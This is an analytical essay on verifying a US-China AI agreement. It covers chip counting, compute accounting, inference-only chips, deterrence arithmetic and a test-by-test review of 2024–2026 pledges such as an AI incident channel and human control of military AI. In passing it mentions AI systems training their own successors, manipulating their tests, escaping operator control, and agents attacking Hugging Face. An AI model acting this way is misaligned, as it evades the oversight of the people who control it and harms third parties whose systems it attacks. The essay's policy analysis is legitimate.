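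### Following the chips

Inspectors can count chips but not data or algorithms, which a developer can copy at will. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect compute to stay central to AI. Chips made for AI also far outperform other hardware. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

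Harack and colleagues think that spying is of limited use for checking whether a state follows rules about computation, because outsiders can't see what the state's chips are doing without its cooperation.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can work together on one training run. Inspectors would first count the chips on visits or at the factories that make them, then use cameras to confirm that the chips have not moved. Future chips might also report their location by responding to messages from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near the server. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training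 runs and dangerous research. The draft relies heavily on verification because the parties would not trust each other.

The first count of chips would be hard to get right. Fithian argues that chips leave long paper trails, since an American business that doesn't report buying them to the tax authority loses large deductions. This is persuasive for companies, but government agencies pay no tax, and buyers of smuggled chips have little reason to keep receipts. If smuggled chips really make up about a fifth of China's computing supply, inspectors there would have to count many chips whose owners don't want to reveal where they got them. An amnesty for owners who declare their chips before a deadline would help.

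### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and sorted the possible checks into six layers. Their RAND working paper has not had formal peer review.

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Some versions are common, but none is proven against a hostile state |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
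| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches of any kind | Could start soon, effect uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Breaches of any kind | Could start soon, effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Breaches of any kind | In use, but hard for third parties to confirm |

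Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. The layers are also largely independent, so one can fail without undermining the others. For now, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three layers that use hardware. They also warn that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power.

Several of the hardware checks support what researchers call compute accounting. A data centre records everything its chips have done. The verifier reruns part of the declared work to see whether the results match, then adds up the chip-hours. The data centre passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

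A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 95 percent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, so the unexplained hours would take almost eight months to add up to a run of that size. A country with 100,000 such chips would have 3.6 million unexplained hours every month, more than enough for such a run, so the verifier must account for a larger share of the hours when a country has more chips.

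### The shared data centre

To rerun a company's work, the verifier needs the company's code and data, which no company would hand to a foreign rival. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre. Both governments would inspect the building, the machines and the software until each was satisfied that nothing could leak. The centre would take in companies' data and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run had stayed below the cap. Ordinary data centres would also need new special-purpose devices to record what their chips do.

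Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard for themselves. They assumed that small data centres could jointly train large models with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence services would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover that work too. Their verdicts on different kinds of agreement vary a good deal:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
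|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

If the effort began in 2027, the checks for a compute cap would be ready around 2032, after at least one change of American president. Governments could start sooner with cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. They suggest, for example, slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send out written answers but too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. This would probably need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any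 code.

Each side would worry about verification equipment that the other built alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification may be suitable for joint research, although a partner could plant a hidden weakness in anything the two sides build together. American and Soviet scientists set a good precedent in 1988, when they measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later, their governments brought two long-delayed testing treaties into force.

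Chinese and Western researchers have now written about AI verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Judging by their names, these roughly involve people checking conduct, technical evidence for a particular claim, and equipment in chips or data centres. The researchers consider the approaches complementary and some of the mechanisms more mature than others, and they want more testing and more contact with officials and industry. They can't commit either government, but negotiators would find it easier to start with a list written by experts from both countries than with an American one.

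### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions proposed a pause of about ten years that would rely on chip design. Factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, meant for running finished models. These chips would restrict operations that training requires, and manufacturers could also set them to run only models that had passed safety tests. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the restriction would also apply to an AI system trying to train its own successor.

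This is more plausible than it sounds because one Dutch company makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and one German company makes their mirrors. But factories would need time to switch, and the old chips would keep working. Governments would first have to register nearly all the old chips and verify that nobody was training on them, and Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are still in development. So for its first years, the pause would depend on the same unfinished checks as any other compute cap.

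Fithian also points out that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI, so a secret project large enough to advance the frontier would be very difficult there. That should reassure Washington, but Beijing would have to trust a country with far more chips to spare.

### How much trust a check can replace

In the earlier example, a sincere government that would lose 20 if its rival exploited its restraint needed to be 80 percent sure of the rival. If checks reveal a breach early enough to cut the loss to 5, the confidence needed falls to 50 percent, and if they cut the loss to 1, it falls to 17 percent. It reaches zero only if the checks remove the loss entirely, so otherwise the government still has to judge how far it can trust its rival.

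Checks may also change the rival's behavior, because a government that would like to cheat may comply if it expects to be caught. Other states therefore need confidence in its conduct, whatever its intentions.

A check with a 10 percent chance of finding a breach each month will miss it for a whole year with probability 0.9¹², or 28 percent. It therefore finds the breach within a year 72 percent of the time, if the months are independent. Several independent checks do much better:

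| Independent checks, each finding 10% a month | Found within six months | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | 72% |
| Two | 72% | 92% |
| Three | 85% | 98% |

If a secret training project takes six months, the chance that one check detects it is just short of the 50 percent needed to deter a leader who faces a serious domestic penalty. With three checks, the chance of detection exceeds the 83 percent needed to deter a leader who faces no such penalty. On these numbers, good verification could make up for the lack of a domestic audience able to punish a personalist ruler.

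The chances of detection in different months may not be independent, however, because whatever hid the breach in January may still hide it in February. Suppose that half of all possible breaches would happen where the check has a 20 percent chance of finding them each month, and the other half where it has no chance. The average in the first month is still 10 percent, but the chance of finding the breach within a year is now 47 percent, and it never rises above 50 percent no matter how long the inspectors wait. The same limit applies to adding more checks if they all look in the same places.

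### What else inspectors would see

Inspections good enough to find a breach may also reveal secrets that have nothing to do with it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring reveals an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the new weapon would gain the cheat compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. Leaving out a discount for later gains, the state keeps its promise if

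**(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × W − k**

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The other state ends the deal if it discovers the effort or if the finished weapon appears. The right side is the expected net gain from cheating. With invented values of S = 10, W = 60, k = 1 and λ = 0.10, monitoring must reveal the effort at least 44 percent of the time. If the effort succeeds faster, with λ = 0.15, the minimum rises to 76 percent. AI probably resembles the faster case.

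Openness also has an upper limit. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state may prefer to use the information to attack or outbuild the other. Suppose that happens once τ exceeds 0.60. In the slower case, the states can agree on any level of openness between 0.44 and 0.60. In the faster case, they can't agree, because the least openness that would deter cheating is more than the monitored state can safely allow.

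If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, states could accept any amount of inspection. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is the best argument for a shared data centre, which would let each side check the other's compliance without learning its secrets.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows that inspectors can threaten a ruler personally. The office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also organised his bodyguards, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors had reason to visit both. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman reject the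 view that he resisted inspections mainly to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons. They probably go too far, since Saddam himself gave that explanation after his capture, but the recordings and the sites he protected are strong evidence that he also feared for his safety.

Democracies have refused inspections too. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections because they would have revealed how weak its forces were, and France might then have stopped believing Britain could protect it. In the 1980s the United States proposed unrestricted inspections for the INF Treaty and then decided it couldn't accept them itself.

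Governments often respond by leaving out of an agreement whatever they can't comfortably inspect. The 1963 test ban treaty omitted underground explosions, which would have required intrusive checks, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The 2015 deal with Iran gave inspectors thorough access to civilian nuclear plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, provided no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could easily do likewise, covering commercial data centres but not military ones, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

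### Closed governments and closed companies

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for closed states, especially where the army runs the sites. Inspectors in an open country learn little that isn't already public, but in a closed one they might discover corruption, economic trouble or quarrels within the army. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect two open rivals to reach agreements more easily than a pair that includes a closed state.

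That reasoning applies better to missile factories than to AI laboratories. Although the United States has a free press, its leading AI companies keep their models and methods secret, and they are ahead. The table gives rough judgements of who would lose more from each kind of exposure.

| What an inspection might expose | Who would lose more |
|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | The United States, because its companies lead |
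| How many chips a country has and how it got them | China, because of smuggling and because a low count would reveal weakness |
| Military uses of AI | China, somewhat, because less is already public |
| How the security services watch citizens | China |

A Chinese government with few chips would be in a similar position to Britain in the 1930s, since an honest count of them might encourage its rival to press harder. The trade-off is probably harder for American companies when inspectors visit commercial data centres, and harder for the Chinese state when they visit government ones. The two governments might agree to exchange unequal visits, but neither will find the other's worries entirely convincing.

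Civilian secrets matter more for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 kinds of military technology that also have civilian uses, looking at how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are alike, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

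| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles after 1970) | Modest prospects, with limited inspections (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (drones, cyber weapons) |

AI models clearly belong in the dead zone, since students and armies already use the same ones. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data. They think most of the excluded technologies would also have many uses and look alike in their military and civilian versions, but add that states had little to gain from restricting them. The lack of agreements on those technologies is therefore weak evidence about AI chips.

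A compute cap would require inspectors to distinguish large training runs from small ones, which is easier than telling a military model from a civilian one. Large clusters may therefore belong in the same category as warships, for which Vaynman and Volpe found that states relied on their own intelligence or on strictly limited inspections. This could change, as it has for other technologies. Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets around 1970, while satellites became harder to classify as their uses multiplied. If developers learn to train frontier models across many small sites, large and small runs will be harder to tell apart.

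Vaynman and Volpe also assume that governments care most about their armed forces and nearly as much about economic power. A government convinced that AI was dangerous might then override its companies' objections to inspection. But if the army uses the companies' models, the training methods are military secrets as well as commercial ones, so officials may object too.

### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for setting aside everything but verification. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, is a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She wants a pact that would work even if the two governments never trust each other or share values, because both want to avoid losing control of AI or making biological attacks easier. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the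 share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow down. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks it is enough to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that both governments are better off complying.

If that worked, regime type would matter as little as trust. An assessor could stop asking what Xi Jinping's colleagues think of him, or who will win the next American election, and ask only about sensors and inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's theory and the arithmetic of three independent checks both support her to a point. In the theory, with sufficient monitoring, it makes no difference whether either state has aggressive aims.

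However, only one of Wagman's warning signs, an unusual rise in computing, would show up clearly in checks on chips. Inspectors would need to see inside the laboratories, where companies have most to hide, to learn how much research AI does by itself or whether a model is trying to manipulate its tests. Wagman also needs violators to face serious consequences, which detection doesn't guarantee. Inspectors proved that Syria had used chemical weapons, yet Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for years afterward.

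### Making a breach expensive through trade

Other countries can raise the penalty for cheating by threatening to restrict trade with a country that breaks the agreement. In the earlier example, a leader who would gain 10 by cheating and lose only 12 from the foreign response if caught will cheat unless the chance of timely discovery is above 83 percent. If lost trade adds 8 to the penalty, the figure falls to 50 percent, the same as with a domestic penalty of 8. The threat of lost trade could thus replace punishment by voters or party elders. But it is easier to hurt a country's exporters than to make its leader care, and a ruler who can pass half of the added harm on to the population feels only 4 of it, which raises the figure to about 63 percent.

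Trade threats can also hurt the country that makes them. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China responded with tariffs of 125 percent and restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In May the two governments agreed to suspend most of the increases. Each had shown that it could hurt the other but didn't want to continue for long. After the Supreme Court's ruling on emergency powers, a president might also need Congress's approval for broad tariffs.

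Threats could also help bring about an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Pressure is probably better suited to starting negotiations than to sustaining an agreement. If Beijing signed only under pressure, it would have reason to leave as soon as the pressure eased. A threat that only Washington can make also does not address Beijing's worry that Washington will break its word. An agreement that relied on trade would have to give each side something to withhold, such as American market access and Chinese rare earths. Drafters could list the permitted measures in advance and have an outside panel authorise them. The World Trade Organization has similar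 rules, under which a country that wins a dispute can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser. Those rules have worked poorly since 2019, when the United States blocked appointments to the appeals body, which shows the risk of relying on a panel that one powerful member can disable.

### What still depends on the regime

A cooperative check can begin and continue only if the host government allows it. An American company may demand a warrant, and a court may side with it. China's leadership could admit inspectors overnight or expel them just as quickly, and nobody could appeal. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. States that had expected deception from each other may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. This argument would apply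 to Washington and Beijing, and it suggests that a change of leader could be an opportunity as well as a danger.

Some of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification depend more on politics than others. A power meter works the same way in Texas and in Guizhou, but the hardware layers need years of research. Whistleblowers and interviews could help almost at once, but they work much better where people can speak without fear. An American engineer could report a breach to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who reported one would risk prison. Until the hardware improves, Beijing would learn more from these checks about American compliance than Washington would about Chinese compliance. Intelligence services could make up some of the difference, though their evidence is hard to show to anyone else.

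Finding undeclared sites also depends on the regime. A chip register covers only the chips inspectors know about. Finding others takes informants, spies or a right to visit places the host would rather not show, and improving the shared data centre would not change that.

Even good equipment will produce false alarms. If 50 compliant data centres each have a 1 percent chance of triggering a false alarm every month, at least one will do so in about 40 percent of months. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes no false alarms, but they note that a high rate would make any deal harder to keep, because a state might be punished despite complying. Deciding which alarms to believe could become a partisan quarrel in Washington, while officials in Beijing might hesitate to tell Xi that an alarm was false. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a verification device can also switch chips off, several parties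 should have to approve its use. This would prevent one government from using the switch as a weapon, but it would also let a violator's allies withhold approval.

Detection also does not help against a government that leaves openly, as the United States left the Iran deal. Unlike meters and inspectors, inference-only chips can delay such a government, because its older training chips wear out and are not replaced. Suppose a country began the pause with 100,000 chips that could train frontier models, and after some years only 20,000 still worked. A training run that once took five months would now take 25, so a new leader who left the agreement would have to wait about two years for the benefit, or build new factories first. Rivals would have that long to respond, whatever notice period the treaty contained. A leader who left in the first year of the pause, though, could start training almost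 at once, because nearly all the old chips would still work.

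## The tests applied to American and Chinese pledges, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, the United States and China have agreed mainly to keep humans in charge of weapons and to talk about AI. These are smaller commitments than limits on chips or training, which the two countries have never promised each other. All of them are political commitments, so either leader can drop them at once.

### What they have promised

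The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as risk management, while China saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship. In its account on gov.cn, Beijing stressed that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

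In November 2024, two months before leaving office, Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, and they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made the same promise about its own weapons in 2022, so China's agreement was the new part.

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was the first to mention new talks on AI, and China's foreign ministry later confirmed them, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The ministry's spokesman said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

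When Xi came to Washington in September, the two governments named the dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both announcements. Neither government set an opening date for the channel. The Greek outlet InfoCom points out that they also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

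Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The September announcements had also promised another exchange on AI by November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, but neither a session of the dialogue nor an opening date for the channel. The leaders' next chance to add details is the G20 summit in Miami, which The Standard's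 *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. Tariffs may take up most of their time there.

### What each side left out

| Meeting | Both governments | American side only | Chinese side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | | |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue and the incident channel | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence"; next exchange "by" November | The name "AI Dialogue"; next exchange "in" November |
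| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Cooperation on AI safety | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always "under human control" |

In September the two sides used different names for AI. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. When asked about the term, the Chinese foreign ministry politely avoided adopting it, saying that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). Even this seemingly trivial difference could cause trouble if an ordinary hacking program caused damage and one side argued that this was not an "SI incident".

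The difference over Shenzhen is much more serious. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks doesn't mention weapons. If a Chinese drone later attacked a ship without anyone's approval, Washington would be accusing Beijing of breaking a promise Beijing had never published. American critics of Trump would have the same problem, because they could quote only a television interview. Beijing did confirm Bessent's news in May, so it may also confirm this.

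Bessent also described the promise in three different ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a missile defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile. The last might allow a general to approve an invasion and leave every later decision to machines.

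### Neither has promised to slow down

Neither government has promised to slow the development of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. Bessent told CNBC, "We must stay ahead." Xi said at the White House in September, "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". According to AFP, he added that AI must stay under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders. Xi sounds more cautious than Trump, but a government can want human control of AI and still develop it as fast as it can.

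Trump's own position is unclear. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. After Shenzhen he told Fox News, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). He then ruled out any regulations that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, came closer to asking for restraint. According to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, he said the "fairness" both leaders had endorsed in September meant, among other things, not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages". That reads like a complaint about American policy, and he offered no Chinese limit in exchange.

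### Two existing pledges, test by test

A government would break the incident channel pledge if it knew of a serious AI accident that threatened the other country and kept quiet. It would break the military pledge if it let a machine start a major military action without a human decision. The verdicts in the table are judgements. "Pass" means the other government has a real reason to rely on the pledge, and "fail" means it has almost none.

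| Test | Incident channel | Humans in military decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a breach at home | Weak: few people would punish silence towards a rival, but silence often gains little | Fail: with no agreed text, nobody can show that a breach occurred |
| Legal form | Fail: the announcements create no duty to report anything | Fail: an official's remarks in an interview |
| Chance of hiding a breach | Weak: victims may notice an intrusion, but not an accident inside a foreign laboratory | Fail: outsiders can't see how the software reaches a decision |
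| Openness of the state | Weak: American companies have published incidents, but no Chinese institution could expose a cover-up | Fail: both armies keep such systems secret |
| Knowledge of the rival's progress | Pass: the channel works without it | Weak: each army may fear that the other's machines are faster |
| Signals of intent | Weak: a government that meant to hide accidents would also agree to a hotline | Fail: neither has given up an autonomous weapon |
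| Control over companies | Weak: no federal law makes American companies report | Pass: armies decide how to use what they buy |
| Technical checks on compute | Weak: computer logs can support a report but can't prove that nothing else happened | Fail: counting chips doesn't show who gives orders |

The first test that **the incident channel** fails is legal form, and the present leaders are the cause. Governments as different as the United States and the Soviet Union have accepted precise duties to report accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident whose radiation could affect them, and lists the facts it must supply. The United States and China both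 belong to the convention, and Trump and Xi could have agreed on something similar for AI.

The weak domestic penalty matters less here because the gain from a breach is often small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding an intrusion spares a government 2 units of embarrassment but does it 12 units of harm if the victim traces the intrusion and takes it for an attack. Reporting is the better choice if the chance of tracing is above 17 percent. For an accident that never leaves the laboratory, the chance of tracing is close to zero, so the government will probably say nothing.

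Washington may also not know about the accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. California gives companies up to 15 days to report most incidents, which is far too long if an agent is still attacking foreign computers. The company may not know at first either. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

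Regime type matters when officials have to report bad news to their superiors. In 2003 officials in Beijing understated the number of SARS cases until a military doctor contradicted them. A Chinese official would have similar reasons to delay reporting an embarrassing AI accident. China has also ignored existing channels during disputes, when a hotline is most valuable. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

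**The military pledge** fails the first test. The immediate cause is its wording, which the present leaders could improve. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough. If a targeting system sent an officer 100 recommendations an hour and he approved them all, a human would be involved in every decision, but only for an average of 36 seconds each.

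Even with better wording, the pledge would fail the third test. An army can add or remove a request for human approval by changing software, so a peacetime inspection would prove little about what the army would do in wartime. This problem comes from the subject of the pledge, so it would also arise between two democracies.

The signals are discouraging too. Frudd reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, seven weeks before Shenzhen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its enemies. He worries that, without clear limits, commanders on either side will come to depend on AI's advice under pressure.

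The promise about nuclear weapons is more believable than the broader promise, although outsiders can't verify either. No leader gains much by letting a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war, and a ruler who guards his personal power would be especially unwilling to give up that decision. But an army that lets machines control drones or air defences may win battles by being faster, so leaders are much more tempted to break the broader promise.

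### A cap on training compute

The verdicts below apply to a hypothetical formal agreement between the American and Chinese governments on a mutual cap on training compute, covering government projects as well as companies. Neither government has offered such a cap.

| Test | American promise | Chinese promise |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a breach at home | Weak: voters like safety rules, but many would accept that China had cheated first | Fail: outsiders can't identify a group able to punish Xi |
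| Legal form | Fail: the next president could leave | Weak: ratification adds no real veto, though policy may change less often |
| Chance of hiding a breach | Fail: six months may be enough to train a forbidden model | Fail: the same, and many smuggled chips are missing from any official count |
| Openness of the state | Weak: companies publish little about their compute | Fail: foreigners know almost nothing about government projects |
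| Knowledge of the rival's progress | Weak: Beijing can test released models but not those that companies hold back | Weak: the estimated lag is four to eight months, and secret models could change it |
| Signals of intent | Fail: Washington is tightening chip controls and says it must stay ahead | Fail: Beijing has given up nothing of its own |
| Control over companies | Weak: without a new law, courts could suspend an order | Weak: Beijing can make companies obey, or make them help it cheat |
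| Technical checks on compute | Fail: the tools may need until about 2032 | Fail: the same |

The causes differ from one promise to the next:

| Promise | First test failed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Legal form | Present leaders |
| Humans in military decisions | Price of a breach at home | Present leaders, who left the wording vague |
| Compute cap, American side | Legal form | Regime type |
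| Compute cap, Chinese side | Price of a breach at home | Regime type, and Xi's personal control |

Regime type is therefore the first obstacle only for the promise that nobody has made. An American president can leave an agreement without Congress, and elections regularly produce presidents who want to. In China, outsiders can see nobody who could hold the leader to his word. These weaknesses need different remedies, so an agreement that treated the two countries identically would probably fix only one.

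Both sides also fail the test of whether a breach would be hard to hide, and regime type has little to do with that. In the earlier example, deterring a leader who faced no domestic penalty required an 83 percent chance that inspectors would discover a breach in time. No existing verification system offers that high a chance.

The present leaders may also be helping the smaller pledges succeed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. He meant it as a compliment, but the assurance covers only their time in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

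The AI talks also depend on the trade talks. Bessent set up the dialogue with He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with Washington (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), and in September the trade teams discussed AI before the leaders did (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Both men can reach their leaders quickly, which helps. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Washington has proposed new tariffs of up to 20 percent on Chinese goods. If the truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would also be handling the trade dispute.

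### What experts expect from the dialogue

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is among the more pessimistic Americans. According to VOA, he thinks September's results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. He still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks.

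In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recommend limiting the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated agreement and no discussion of export controls. They also want senior officials to attend with technical experts, a lesson they draw from the stalled Geneva talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a conversation about risks is the most realistic goal. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones.

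In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren make a somewhat more ambitious proposal for a permanent body, modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in them. The maritime precedent is less reassuring than that suggests, because China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

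Chinese scholars who favour the dialogue have similarly limited hopes. Xiao Qian, writing on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, suggests beginning with misuse by criminals and terrorists, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina reports the view from Tsinghua that a "sweeping cooperation framework" would be "unrealistic", and that joint exercises and communication about incidents would be more useful. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wants working teams to put the leaders' understandings into practice (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Others doubt Washington's motives. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators said before the September summit that the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the race.

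Few of these people expect the dialogue to produce a cap. Wagman's pact and Salib and Goldstein's mutual slowdown go much further, but they are arguments about what the two governments should do. The narrower proposals are more plausible as forecasts, but they would not slow the race. Someone who thinks the speed of development is the main danger could therefore consider the dialogue a failure even if it achieved all its aims.

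### Changes that would make the pledges more credible

The incident channel needs one text that both governments publish in both languages. It could require each government to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system run from its territory had entered or damaged computers in the other country without permission, or had escaped its operator's control and might do so. That definition would work whether officials called the system AI or SI. The notice should give the time of the incident, the networks affected, whether the system is still running and what the operator has done to stop it, but it need not include the model's code or weights.

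Each government should name an office that answers day and night, and the two should test the line every month. The agreement should bar either government from suspending the line over an unrelated dispute. These terms would make an unanswered call a breach, though they wouldn't force anyone to answer. Congress would have to make American companies report such incidents to the government within hours, and Beijing would need an equivalent rule that protects the official who reports the incident.

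The two governments could also measure each other's honesty. If China independently detected ten intrusions by American AI agents and the United States had reported eight of them, China could estimate that the United States reports about 80 percent of the incidents that reach China. The estimate would not cover accidents that stay inside American laboratories. As a first trial, the two sides could fill in a notice for the Hugging Face attack to see what information they would have needed.

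The military pledge should start with what both governments have already put in writing. Trump and Xi could restate the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons in a joint document, since Biden made it for the American side. They could then list a few other decisions that need human approval, such as a missile strike on the other country's territory or an attack on its early-warning satellites. The pledge should replace the word "involved" with a rule that a named officer, with the authority and time to refuse, must approve each such attack. The list would fit naturally in the memorandum on crisis communication that the two armies are planning.

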